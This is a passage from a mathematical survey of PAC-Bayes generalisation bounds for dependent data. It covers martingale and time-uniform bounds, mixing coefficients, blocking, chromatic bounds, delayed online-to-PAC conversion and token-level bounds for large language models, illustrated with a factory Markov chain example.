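Here b(θ) is the conditional risk, which must stay the same from step to step for each predictor under the prior. The silent classifier violates this condition. The label-repeating predictor satisfies it from the second step on, because its conditional risk is then 0.05 in either state. If this is the only predictor considered and it makes 500 errors in 10,000 steps, the kl form bounds its risk by 0.062. The square-root form, which follows from the kl form, gives 0.075.

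### What the bound covers on the path actually taken

For the silent classifier, R̄_n can be read directly off the log. Each normal step is followed by a conditional risk of 0.05 and each faulty step by 0.95, so, up to a term of at most 0.45/n,

R̄_n = 0.05 + 0.9r, and hence R̄_n − r = 0.1 · (1/2 − r).

The martingale bound thus controls a tenth of the gap between the training risk and the stationary risk of 1/2. The other nine tenths are R − R̄_n, which depends on how the machine divided its time between the two states. In the 21% of logs where the independent-data bound failed, the average conditional risk usually exceeded the training risk by only 0.002 or 0.003.

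Suppose a log has 100 steps and the machine is normal throughout, which happens for about one log in 320. The silent classifier's training risk is 0 and its average conditional risk is 0.0545. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 69, the bound is 0.17. This bound holds for the average conditional risk along that path, but the stationary risk is 0.5. After 1,000 normal steps, which this chain would almost never produce, the bound would be 0.055 and the average conditional risk 0.0505. An engineer who took 0.055 as the classifier's long-run error rate would underestimate it by a factor of nine.

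The martingale bound does not require stationarity, ergodicity or mixing, so it also holds for the factory where a coin toss decided whether the machine was sound or defective. After a few readings the conditional risk is practically 0.1 or 0.9, so R̄_n reflects the risk for the machine the factory actually has. The bound does not cover a crisis that has not yet happened, because R̄_n averages only over the steps in the log.

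To reach the next step, a user can add the discrepancy. By its definition, R_{n+1}(ρ) is at most R̄_n(ρ) plus the discrepancy for equal weights, so

R_{n+1}(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + disc + λc²/(8n) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

For the 20 alarm classifiers, the sample terms total 0.017, about half of the 0.035 in Kuznetsov and Mohri's uniform bound. The discrepancy is as hard to estimate as before.

Conditioning on the past also lets a user train the prior on part of the log, even though that part is not independent of the rest. If the user trains the prior on the first m observations and computes the training risk only on the later ones, each later D_t still has mean zero given everything before it, including the data used to train the prior. Catoni's bound then holds for the average conditional risk over the later steps. With 20 classifiers this does not tighten the bound, because halving the data cancels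 the reduction in KL(ρ||μ). It can help with a large network, where the divergence from an uninformed prior is usually what makes the bound vacuous.

In *Information on trajectories*, Balsubramani (2026) keeps the data, classifier and martingale fixed at the scale of a deep network and changes only the prior. An uninformed prior gives a vacuous bound, and a prior centred on pretrained weights gives a tight one.

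*PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies a martingale bound of this kind to short trajectories of linear systems. The paper bounds the one-step prediction risk using the fit on the trajectory, the divergence from the prior and a concentration term. This bound motivates a training objective made of the first two terms.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

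An engineer may recompute the bound every evening and stop collecting data when the number looks good. The sample size then depends on the data, and a theorem for a fixed n no longer applies. Fortunately, the martingale argument extends to all sample sizes at once. Define

W_t = E_μ exp(s(D_1 + ... + D_t) − ts²c²/8).

By the one-step argument above, the expected value of W_{t+1} given the past is at most W_t. Such a process is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Markov's inequality gives the same probability for a single time only. With s = λ/n for some reference size n, Ville's inequality yields, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 1 and all ρ,

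R̄_t(ρ) ≤ r_t(ρ) + λc²/(8n) + n(KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/(λt),

where r_t is the training risk on the first t observations. At t = n this is Catoni's bound, so validity at all other times costs nothing.

Chugg and colleagues turn this into a general recipe:

1. Find a non-negative supermartingale for each θ.
2. Average it over the prior.
3. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula.
4. Apply Ville's inequality.

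The posterior may change at every step, and the loss function at step t may depend on earlier observations, so the recipe applies directly to a forecaster that uses past readings. For other bounds, including those that apply a general convex function to the two risks, the recipe replaces the supermartingale with a process that runs backwards in time. This version requires exchangeable data, meaning data whose joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. The factory log is not exchangeable, because shuffling it would break up its long runs.

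One weakness of the formula above is that its first term does not shrink as t grows. Chugg and colleagues also average the supermartingale over s, with normally distributed weights of variance β. Working out the integral gives

R̄_t(ρ) − r_t(ρ) ≤ (1/t) · √((S/β) · (2KL(ρ||μ) + 2 ln(1/δ) + ln S)), with S = 1 + βtc²/4.

The formula printed in their paper lacks the factor 2 before the first two terms, and a sum of independent normal variables violates it when δ is small. For the 20 classifiers, with δ = 0.05, λ = 692 at n = 10,000, and β = 0.006, the limits on the gap are as follows.

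| Observations t | Fixed λ | Average over s |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 20,000 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0065 |

The fixed λ is better near the sample size for which the user chose it, but the average is better if the log may run much longer.

### Losses with bounded variance only

In 2023 Haddouche and Guedj, in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales*, dropped the assumption that losses are bounded and kept only a bound on their variance. They use a supermartingale that Bercu and Touati found in 2008. In the slightly sharper form of Chugg and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and ρ,

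R̄_n(ρ) − r(ρ) ≤ (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/(sn) + (s/(6n)) · Σ E_ρ[D_t² + 2E[D_t² | Z_1, ..., Z_{t−1}]].

Both squared terms involve the unknown conditional risk, so a numerical bound still requires the user to supply a limit on the conditional variance.

For losses that are never negative, Chugg and colleagues give a simpler bound with a short proof. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. If m is the conditional second moment of the loss, taking expectations gives

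E[exp(sD_t) | past] ≤ exp(sR_t) · (1 − sR_t + s²m/2) ≤ exp(s²m/2).

So s²m/2 replaces Hoeffding's s²c²/8. If m never exceeds 1, the limit for the 20 classifiers' prior and n = 10,000 is 0.035, however large a single loss may be. An upper limit on the risk does not require bounded losses because an unexpectedly huge loss raises the training risk. The training risk can understate the risk when a large loss could have occurred but did not, and the second moment controls how much such losses can add to the risk.

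Chugg and colleagues warn that there is "no free lunch" in these theorems, which make no explicit assumption about the data but require the conditions on the losses to hold given every possible past. The bound may be meaningless for a badly behaved process. For example, a series whose volatility can jump without limit has no usable m.

### Counting every token of a text

The largest application so far is to language models. A language model predicts a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Earlier bounds treated each document as one independent observation and were non-vacuous only for models compressed so heavily that their output was ungrammatical. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts each of the m tokens as an observation.

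The loss of a model h on a token is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to that token, measured in bits. This can be arbitrarily large, so they mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With mixing weight α and a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss then varies over a range of at most log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits. A small added component of the model chooses α separately for each token. The prior P gives more weight to models with a shorter compressed description. A model that compresses to C bits costs at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C in the bound. The proof applies Azuma's inequality to each model and divides δ among the models in proportion to P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

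average conditional loss ≤ average training loss + Δ · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)),

where Δ is the root mean square of the ranges. All the mass is on one model, and ln(1/P(h)) is then the KL divergence from the prior.

They evaluated Meta's LLaMA2 models, compressed to 2 bits per weight, on the Amber dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Top-1 error is how often the model's most probable token is not the actual next token.

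| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The bound is worse for the larger models because the square-root term grows with model size. A rough calculation with α = 0.1 gives a range of 18 bits and a square-root term of about 1.2 bits for the smallest model and 3.6 bits for the largest. The remainder is about 3.1 bits for the smallest and 2.7 bits for the largest, as expected, since the larger model fits the text better. On a smaller dataset of 9 billion tokens, the 124-million-weight GPT2 model has a bound of 7.61 bits, compared with 10.5 for the best simple Markov chain, which predicts each token from the previous one alone.

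These bounds limit the loss on tokens drawn afresh after contexts that occur in the training text, but not the loss on new contexts. If a context nearly determines its next token, a fresh draw will usually return the token in the training text, so a model can achieve a low loss by memorising it. Lotfi and colleagues answer that the next token is often uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence, so memorising the text could not produce a low loss overall. They also approximated the bounded loss for GPT2 models of different sizes by resampling tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on other tasks. However, those models come in only four sizes, and nearly any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly.

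The restriction to seen contexts doesn't matter when those are the contexts users care about. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and replace individual amino acids, so the contexts they give the model are close to those in training. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound is 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

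## Measures of dependence over time

The martingale bounds hold for any process, but they limit only the average conditional risk along the log. Bounding the marginal risk R(θ) requires a number for how quickly the influence of the machine's past fades. Probabilists have proposed many such measures, and a process can count as weakly dependent under one but not under another.

### Mixing coefficients

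Take a stationary process. Let A be any event that depends only on observations up to time 0, and B any event that depends only on observations from time k onwards. If the process forgets its past, learning that A happened hardly changes the probability of B. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, lists eight ways to measure the change. The φ-mixing coefficient is the largest change that any past can cause:

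φ(k) = sup |P(B | A) − P(B)|, over all A with P(A) > 0 and all B.

The β-mixing coefficient averages over pasts. Split the possible pasts into finitely many events A_1, ..., A_I and the possible futures into B_1, ..., B_J. Then

β(k) = sup ½ · Σ_i Σ_j |P(A_i ∩ B_j) − P(A_i)P(B_j)|, over all such splits.

The coefficient β(k) is the expected total variation distance between the conditional distribution of the future given the past and its unconditional distribution, where the future starts k steps after the past ends. The weakest of the common coefficients is α(k) = sup |P(A ∩ B) − P(A)P(B)|, where A ranges over events in the past and B over events in that future. A process is strongly mixing if α(k) tends to zero as k grows, β-mixing if β(k) does, and φ-mixing if φ(k) does.

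For a stationary Markov chain, the coefficients at lag k depend only on the joint distribution of X_0 and X_k, a consequence of the Markov property that *On the central limit question for strictly stationary, reversible Markov chains* (2025) describes as well known. In the factory chain, the four possible pairs of states have probability (1 ± 0.9^k)/4 each, against 1/4 if the two times were independent. Each of the four terms in the sum is therefore 0.9^k/4, and β(k) = 0.9^k/2. The φ-coefficient has the same value, and α(k) is half of it. For example, β(1) = 0.45 and β(50) ≈ 0.0026. For another switching probability p, |1 − 2p| replaces 0.9. Including the sensor reading does not change these coefficients, provided that it depends only on the machine's current state.

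The φ- and β-coefficients agree here only because the two states are equally likely. Suppose the machine breaks with probability 0.001 per step and recovers with probability 0.099, so that it is faulty 1% of the time. Correlations again shrink as 0.9^k, but φ(k) is now 0.99 · 0.9^k and β(k) only about 0.02 · 0.9^k. Starting in the faulty state strongly affects the distribution of the next few states, but such starts are rare, so they add little to the average that defines β(k).

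### Mixing time and pseudo-spectral gap

For Markov chains there are two further measures, each a single number. One is the mixing time t_mix, used earlier to bound the bias of a non-stationary start. It is defined from the worst-start distance d(k), which equals φ(k) for a stationary ergodic chain, a 1968 result of Davydov that Karagulyan and Alquier recall. Such a chain therefore has a finite mixing time exactly when it is φ-mixing. The factory chain has t_mix = 7. For small p the mixing time is about 0.35/p, so a machine that switches once in a thousand steps has t_mix = 347.

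Paulin introduced the pseudo-spectral gap to cover chains that look different when time runs backwards. The transition operator P turns a function f of the state into the function (Pf)(x), the expected value of f one step after state x. The operator P* does the same for the time-reversed chain. In the product (P*)^k P^k, constant functions have eigenvalue 1. The spectral gap γ of this product is the distance from 1 down to the rest of its spectrum, or zero if some non-constant function also has eigenvalue 1. Then

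γ_ps = max over k ≥ 1 of γ((P*)^k P^k)/k.

The factory chain is reversible, so it has the same law in both directions and P* = P. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9. For k = 1 the product has eigenvalues 1 and 0.81, which gives a gap of 0.19. For k = 2 the gap is 0.344, or 0.172 per step, and the gap per step is smaller still for larger k, so γ_ps = 1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p) = 0.19.

Other chains need a larger k. For example, a chain's state could be the last two tosses of a fair coin. Consecutive states share one toss, so the gap for k = 1 is zero. States two steps apart are independent, so the gap for k = 2 is 1, and γ_ps = 1/2.

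The definition is easier to read in terms of correlations. Let ρ(k) be the largest correlation between any function of X_0 and any function of X_k. The second-largest eigenvalue of (P*)^k P^k is ρ(k)², so

γ_ps = max over k of (1 − ρ(k)²)/k.

A chain thus has a positive pseudo-spectral gap exactly when, for some k, no function of the present state correlates perfectly with a function of the state k steps later.

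Paulin proves that the gap γ_ps is at least 1/(2t_mix) and that, on a finite state space, t_mix is at most (1 + 2 ln 2 + ln(1/π_min))/γ_ps, where π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. For the factory chain, these inequalities give a gap of at least 0.071 and a mixing time of at most 16, both within a factor of three of the true values. The gap is more closely related than the mixing time to the variance of averages. Paulin's variance inequality limits the variance of the training risk to 4/γ_ps ≈ 21 times its value for independent data, and the true factor is about 19.

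If the machine switches at every step (p = 1), the mixing time is infinite, γ_ps is zero and β(k) is 1/2 for every k. This dependence does not harm the silent classifier, whose training risk is always within 1/(2n) of its true risk of 1/2. It matters for a rule that raises the alarm at every second step, because that rule is right at every step or wrong at every step, depending on the state in which the log starts.

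### Coefficients that take account of size

Mixing coefficients compare probabilities of events and ignore how far apart the values are. If the past affects only the sixth decimal place of a sensor reading, it can still count as strong dependence. Alquier and Wintenberger (2009), in *Model selection for weakly dependent time series forecasting*, therefore use a coefficient that weighs dependence by its size. Call a function f of several observations 1-Lipschitz if it changes by no more than the total distance by which its arguments move. Then

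θ_∞,n = sup |E[f(X_{j_1}, ..., X_{j_l}) | X_0, X_{−1}, ...] − E f(X_{j_1}, ..., X_{j_l})|,

where the supremum covers all 1-Lipschitz f, all sets of at most n future times and all pasts. The process has short memory if this number stays below a constant as n grows.

For the factory's labels, let f count the faulty steps among the next n. After a faulty step, the expected count exceeds n/2 by (0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^n)/2, which approaches 4.5 as n grows. A coupling argument shows that no other f gives a larger excess. One copy of the chain starts from the known state and another from the stationary distribution. At each step, with probability 0.1, a single fair coin sets the state of both copies; otherwise both keep their current states. The copies start in different states with probability 1/2 and still differ after k steps with probability 0.9^k/2, so on average they differ at no more than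 4.5 steps.

Alquier and Wintenberger also bound the coefficient by 2M times the sum of the φ-coefficients, where M is the largest absolute value of an observation. For labels 0 and 1 the bound is 9. Recoding the labels as ±1/2 lowers it to 4.5, the coefficient's exact value.

A moving average X_t = a_0 ξ_t + a_1 ξ_{t−1} + ..., driven by independent noise no larger than C in absolute value, has a dependence coefficient of at most 2C · Σ k|a_k|. With a_k = 0.9^k, the sum is 90. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth, 2026) uses the same sum for linear systems, with matrix norms in place of |a_k|. Calculating this sum requires knowing the system's matrices.

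Abélès and colleagues look only at the expected loss. For each delay d they require a number κ_d such that, for every predictor θ and every time t,

E[R(θ) − ℓ(θ, Z_t) | Z_1, ..., Z_{t−d}] ≤ κ_d.

This number is written φ_d, but it is not the φ-mixing coefficient. The condition is one-sided. The past may raise the expected loss by any amount, because dependence on the past can invalidate an upper bound on the true risk only by making the losses look too small.

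A classifier with error rate e_0 while the factory machine is normal and e_1 while it is faulty has κ_d = |e_0 − e_1| · 0.9^d/2. The silent classifier has error rates 0 and 1, so its κ_d is 0.9^d/2, which equals β(d). A classifier with error rates of 10% in one state and 12% in the other has κ_d = 0.01 · 0.9^d, one fiftieth of β(d), because its losses barely depend on the state.

The one-sidedness can also help. On the machine that is faulty 1% of the time, the classifier that never raises the alarm has κ_d = 0.01 · 0.9^d, and φ(d) is 99 times larger. But the condition must hold for every predictor in the set, and including one that always raises the alarm brings κ_d back up to 0.99 · 0.9^d.

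Abélès and colleagues separate their condition from β-mixing by adding a small dependent perturbation to an independent loss. The loss at each step is an independent coin toss, worth 0 or 1/2, plus b times the machine's state, where b is small. The loss determines the state however small b is, so β(k) stays at 0.9^k/2. The loss-level coefficient κ at delay d is b · 0.9^d/2. With b = 0.01 and a delay of one step, β is 0.45 and κ is 0.0045.

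### Which condition implies which

Bradley's inequalities 2α(k) ≤ β(k) ≤ φ(k) imply that every φ-mixing process is β-mixing and every β-mixing process is strongly mixing. φ-mixing also implies ρ-mixing, meaning that the correlation coefficient ρ(k) tends to zero, and ρ-mixing implies strong mixing. Neither ρ-mixing nor β-mixing implies the other. A bounded process whose φ-coefficients have a finite sum has short memory in the sense of θ_∞, and for losses between 0 and 1 one can take κ_d = φ(d).

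The four processes below show that the conditions differ. The last column is for losses that equal 1 when the observation is on one side of a fixed threshold.

| Process | β(k) | φ(k) | t_mix | γ_ps | Limit of θ_∞,n | κ_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory labels | 0.9^k/2 | 0.9^k/2 | 7 | 0.19 | 4.5 | 0.9^d/2 |
| Gaussian autoregression, a = 0.9 | exponential decay | 1 | infinite | 0.19 | infinite | does not shrink |
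| Coin-flip autoregression | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.5 | at most 2^−d |
| Machine with long runs | at least about 0.6/k | 1 | infinite | 0 | infinite | does not shrink |

In the Gaussian autoregression studied by Karagulyan and Alquier, each value is the previous one multiplied by a, plus independent standard normal noise. With a = 0.9, a chain that starts at 1,000 needs about 62 steps to come within distance 1/4 of its stationary distribution, and one that starts at a million needs about 128. No number of steps is enough for every start, so the mixing time is infinite. But the stationary distribution has a standard deviation of only 2.3, and a stationary path practically never comes near 1,000. The pseudo-spectral gap weights starting points by their stationary probability, so such starts have almost no effect on it. The chain is reversible, and its operator has eigenvalues 1, a, a² and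 so on, with Hermite polynomials as eigenfunctions. P*P therefore has eigenvalues 1, a², a⁴, ..., and γ_ps = 1 − a². For a = 0.9 this is 0.19, the same as for the factory chain, because correlations in both chains fade at the same rate.

The same process shows a gap in an argument by Abélès and colleagues, who write that β-mixing is enough for their condition when losses lie between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 when the value is negative and 0 otherwise, then R = 1/2. After an extremely high value, the expected loss d steps later is still close to zero, so κ_d is at least 1/2 for every d, although β(k) shrinks exponentially. β-mixing is not enough because their condition must hold for almost every past, while β(k) is only an average over pasts. Assuming φ-mixing instead is enough.

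The coin-flip autoregression, which Alquier and Wintenberger take from Andrews, is X_t = (X_{t−1} + ξ_t)/2, where ξ_t is a fair toss worth 0 or 1. In binary notation, each new toss becomes the first digit after the point and pushes the older digits one place to the right. The first digit of X_0 is therefore digit k + 1 of X_k for every k. Taking both A and B to be the event that this digit is 1 gives α(k) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the largest possible value, so the process is not strongly mixing. Its pseudo-spectral gap is zero because the old digits are functions of X_k that correlate perfectly with functions of X_0.

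The old digits have little effect on the numerical value, though. The distance between two paths with the same tosses but different starting values halves at every step, so θ_∞ has a limit of 1/2. A threshold loss depends only on the leading digits, so κ_d is at most 2^−d. A loss that depended on digit 30 would take 30 steps to become independent of the starting value.

Karagulyan and Alquier write that they know of no direct relation between γ_ps and β-mixing. In general, neither γ_ps > 0 nor β-mixing implies the other. For a stationary Markov chain, γ_ps > 0 is equivalent to ρ-mixing by the correlation formula, and Bradley cites such a chain that is ρ-mixing but not β-mixing. Conversely, the machine with long runs is β-mixing but has γ_ps = 0. On a countable state space, γ_ps > 0 does imply β-mixing for a stationary chain. An inequality of Paulin's shows that the distance to the stationary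 distribution then shrinks at the same exponential rate from every state, which Bradley states is equivalent to exponential decay of β.

### Geometric and algebraic decay

How fast φ(k) decays matters as much as whether it decays. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, calls a process geometrically φ-mixing if φ(k) ≤ C · exp(−b k^s) for some positive C, b and s. The factory chain satisfies this with C = 1/2, b = 0.105 and s = 1. Decay is algebraic if φ(k) shrinks only like a power k^−s.

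Dependence decays exponentially in every irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain with finitely many states, and in every φ-mixing Markov chain, whatever its state space. Markov chains with slower decay can therefore satisfy only weaker conditions, such as β-mixing. Slower decay arises when the chain can get stuck for very long periods.

Suppose the factory replaces its machine with one that fixes the length of each normal or faulty run when the run begins, and a run exceeds k steps with probability 1/(k + 1)². The state of the chain consists of the machine's condition and the number of steps left in the run. Runs average 1.6 steps, compared with 20 on the old machine. But the current run lasts at least k more steps with probability about 0.6/k, and in that case the current state determines the state k steps ahead. So β(k) is at least about 0.6/k. It falls below 0.001 after 59 steps on the old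 machine and about 600 on the new one, and below 0.0001 after 81 steps on the old machine and about 6,000 on the new one.

Dependence in autoregressive models can decay exponentially or polynomially. Models with finitely many lags and stable coefficients, the ARMA models of econometrics, have moving-average weights that shrink exponentially. Alquier and Wintenberger also treat autoregressions on the whole past in which the weights beyond lag p sum to order p^−b. For these models, the best achievable rate of learning depends on b.

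No single measure has replaced the others, because the more general ones tend to be harder to calculate. The α- and β-coefficients apply to any stationary process, but they are suprema over all events, and there is seldom a formula for them outside Markov chains and a few other models. The mixing time is a simple number for a chain with known transition probabilities, but it excludes even the Gaussian autoregression. The pseudo-spectral gap covers that process and is an eigenvalue calculation on a finite chain, but it is defined only for Markov data. For a linear system, calculating θ_∞ reduces to a sum over the system's matrices, but using it requires bounded data and losses that vary smoothly with the observations. The condition of Abélès and colleagues can hold where every mixing condition fails, but κ_d depends on the set of predictors as well as on the process, so it has to be recalculated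 when even one classifier is added.

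## Blocking and delay: the effective sample size of dependent data

Neighbouring readings in the factory log are nearly identical, but readings 100 steps apart are almost independent, since β(100) is about 0.00001. A theorem for independent data therefore almost applies to a log thinned to every hundredth reading. Bin Yu made this idea rigorous in 1994, and many bounds on the marginal risk R(θ) from a single mixing trajectory use it.

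### Keeping every d-th reading

Statisticians call Yu's technique blocking. In its simplest form, it works as follows for a spacing d that divides n.

1. Split the log into d interleaved series. Series i contains the readings Z_i, Z_{i+d}, Z_{i+2d} and so on, n/d readings in all.
2. In each series, swap the last reading for an independent copy with the same marginal distribution. By the definition of β, this changes the probability of any event by at most β(d). Do the same for every reading back to the second. The total change is at most (n/d − 1)β(d), and the series now consists of independent readings.
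3. Apply a theorem for independent data to each series. The average of the d training risks is the training risk r(θ) of the full log, so a limit that holds for every series also holds for the log.

The resulting bound is about as wide as one for n/d independent observations, so n/d is the effective sample size. With d series, the dependence also adds about nβ(d) to the failure probability. For the factory chain this is 5,000 · 0.9^d, which falls below δ = 0.05 only when d is at least 110, so the 10,000 readings count as about 90 independent ones.

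Keeping only every 22nd reading of the factory log loses less information than it might seem to, because the 21 readings in between mostly repeat their neighbours. The silent classifier's training risk has a standard deviation of 0.026 on the thinned log, compared with 0.022 on the full log. The variance on the full log corresponds to about 526 independent readings, and the thinned log has 454 readings.

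### Colouring a dependency graph

Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, gave what they believed to be the first PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data. They draw a graph with one node per observation and an edge between any two observations that depend on each other. Then they colour the nodes so that no two connected nodes share a colour. Observations of one colour are independent, so the classical proof works within each colour.

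Let χ* be the smallest number of colours that is enough. The colouring may be fractional, which means that an observation can belong partly to several colours as long as its shares add up to 1. Five observations in a ring, each dependent on its two neighbours, need three whole colours but only 2.5 fractional ones. For losses of 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

kl(r(ρ) || R(ρ)) ≤ (χ*/n) · (KL(ρ||μ) + ln((n/χ* + 1)/δ)).

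This is the kl bound for independent data with n/χ* in place of n. In the proof, exp(N · kl(training risk on the group || R(θ))) has expectation at most N + 1 for a group of N independent observations, so a weighted average of these exponentials over the colours has expectation at most n/χ* + 1. Markov's inequality and the change of measure then apply as before, and because kl is convex, the bounds for the colour groups combine into one bound for the whole sample.

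The theorem applies naturally to ranking. A set of 100 independent items has 9,900 ordered pairs, and pairs that share an item are dependent. The colouring gives these pairs an effective sample size of 50.

On the factory log, no two readings are exactly independent. Every node is joined to every other, χ* = n, and the log counts as a single observation. Ralaivola and colleagues therefore combine colouring with Yu's replacement argument. They cut the log into 2m blocks of a consecutive readings, so n = 2ma, and treat the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Within the odd group, neighbouring blocks are separated by a gap of a readings, and replacing the m blocks with independent ones changes any probability by at most (m − 1)β(a). In the new data only readings from the same block are dependent, so a colours are enough: one for the first reading of every block, one for the second,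 and so on. The ma readings thus count as m. If the bound fails for the whole log, it must fail for the odd or the even half, which doubles the failure probability. The result, for δ > 2(m − 1)β(a), is

kl(r(ρ) || R(ρ)) ≤ (1/m) · (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(2(m + 1)/(δ − 2(m − 1)β(a)))).

The factory chain needs blocks of about 75 readings, which gives m = 66 and leaves 100 readings unused. For a posterior concentrated on one of the 20 classifiers, the right side of the bound is 0.175. A classifier with training risk 1/2 has a true risk of at most 0.77, a gap of at most 0.27. If the training risk is zero, the true risk is at most 0.16, because the kl form is tighter near zero.

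### A prediction game with delayed feedback

Abélès and colleagues derive a bound for dependent data by a different argument, which starts from an imaginary betting game. Gábor Lugosi and Gergely Neu invented this method, called online-to-PAC conversion, for independent data in 2023.

The game has n rounds. In round t, a player chooses a distribution π_t over the predictors and then sees Z_t. The player's gain is G_t(π_t), the average under π_t of

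G_t(θ) = R(θ) − ℓ(θ, Z_t).

A bet on θ wins when the loss of θ is smaller than its true risk R. The player can know R, even though no engineer does in practice, because the game is hypothetical and the proof only uses how well a good player would do.

Suppose someone had bet on the engineer's final posterior ρ in every round. The total gain would have been n(R(ρ) − r(ρ)), which is n times the generalisation gap. Adding and subtracting the player's own gains gives

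R(ρ) − r(ρ) = (1/n) · Σ (G_t(ρ) − G_t(π_t)) + (1/n) · Σ G_t(π_t).

The sum of differences is the player's regret, the amount by which a constant bet on ρ would have beaten the player. The sum of the G_t(π_t) is the player's winnings. The gap can therefore be large only if the regret or the winnings are large. Some algorithms have small regret against every ρ, whatever the data. With independent data the winnings are small too, because the player chooses π_t before seeing Z_t and so has an expected gain of zero in every round.

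On the factory log, the player can win. After a normal step, the silent classifier has conditional risk 0.05, so a bet on it gains 0.45 on average. After a faulty step, a bet on a classifier that almost always raises the alarm gains nearly as much. The equation still holds, but the winnings term is about 0.45, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Abélès and colleagues remove this advantage by delaying the feedback, so that the player must choose π_t from Z_1, ..., Z_{t−d} alone. The expected gain in each round is then at most κ_d, the coefficient of loss-level dependence, which is 0.9^d/2 for the factory chain. A process whose increments have a conditional mean below a small number, rather than equal to zero, is called a near-martingale and satisfies almost the same inequalities as a martingale.

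The delay affects both terms. To bound the winnings, the proof splits the rounds into d interleaved series, as in blocking. Within a series, each round's gain has conditional mean at most κ_d given the earlier rounds of that series, so Hoeffding's lemma applies one round at a time. Jensen's inequality combines the series without a union bound. For losses between 0 and 1, the average winnings are at most κ_d + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

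To bound the regret, Abélès and colleagues use a construction that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. It runs d copies of an ordinary player, and copy i plays only rounds i, i + d, i + 2d and so on. Each copy has seen the result of its last round before it plays again, so it faces a game of n/d rounds without delay. If an ordinary player has regret at most F(N) after N rounds, the d copies together have regret at most d · F(n/d). When F grows like √N, the bound on the regret per round scales like √(d/n).

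The ordinary player can use exponential weights. It starts from the prior μ and after each round multiplies the weight of every predictor θ by exp(ηG_t(θ)), where η > 0 is a fixed learning rate. Its regret against any ρ after N rounds is at most KL(ρ||μ)/η + ηN/2, and this is where the KL divergence enters. Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

R(ρ) − r(ρ) ≤ d · KL(ρ||μ)/(ηn) + η/2 + κ_d + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n).

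With the best η, the terms containing η add up to √(2d · KL(ρ||μ)/n). As with λ in Catoni's bound, the user has to fix η beforehand or accept a looser bound that covers a grid of values, although the 20 classifiers again need no grid.

### Choosing the delay

A longer delay makes κ_d smaller and the square roots larger. Abélès and colleagues work out two cases. If κ_d = C · exp(−d/τ) for constants C and τ, they set d to τ ln n, rounded up. Then κ_d is at most C/n, and the bound has the rate for independent data with n replaced by n/(τ ln n). If κ_d = C · d^−s, the best delay grows like n^(1/(1+2s)) and the bound shrinks only like n^(−s/(1+2s)). For s = 1 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for independent data.

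The factory chain belongs to the exponential case, with C = 1/2 and τ = 9.49, so the standard choice is d = 88. The table shows the bound for the 20 classifiers with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Delay d | n/d | κ_d | Sum of the two square roots | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.049 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.33 |
| 22 | 455 | 0.049 | 0.230 | 0.28 |
| 44 | 227 | 0.005 | 0.325 | 0.33 |
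| 88 | 114 | 0.00005 | 0.459 | 0.46 |

The standard delay gives the right rate for large n, but at n = 10,000 it makes κ_d a thousand times smaller than the best delay of 22 does, and the effective sample size three quarters smaller. The best delay gives a limit of 0.28, which is 16 times the 0.017 that Catoni's bound gives for independent data.

Dependence explains only part of that factor. If the data were independent, κ_d would be zero at d = 1 and the game would still give 0.049, nearly three times Catoni's value. The game bounds the regret and the winnings separately, so it adds two square roots, whereas Catoni's proof has one square root of a sum. The game's constants are also larger.

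The same delay works without the game. Take one fixed θ and apply the interleaved series directly to the exponential moment in Catoni's proof. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average over d series is at most the average of the d exponentials. Within each series, conditioning on the past and Hoeffding's lemma give a factor of at most exp(sκ_d + s²c²/8) per reading, with s = λd/n. Multiplying the n/d factors yields

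E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(λκ_d + λ²c²d/(8n)),

and the rest of Catoni's proof goes through unchanged:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + κ_d + λc²d/(8n) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

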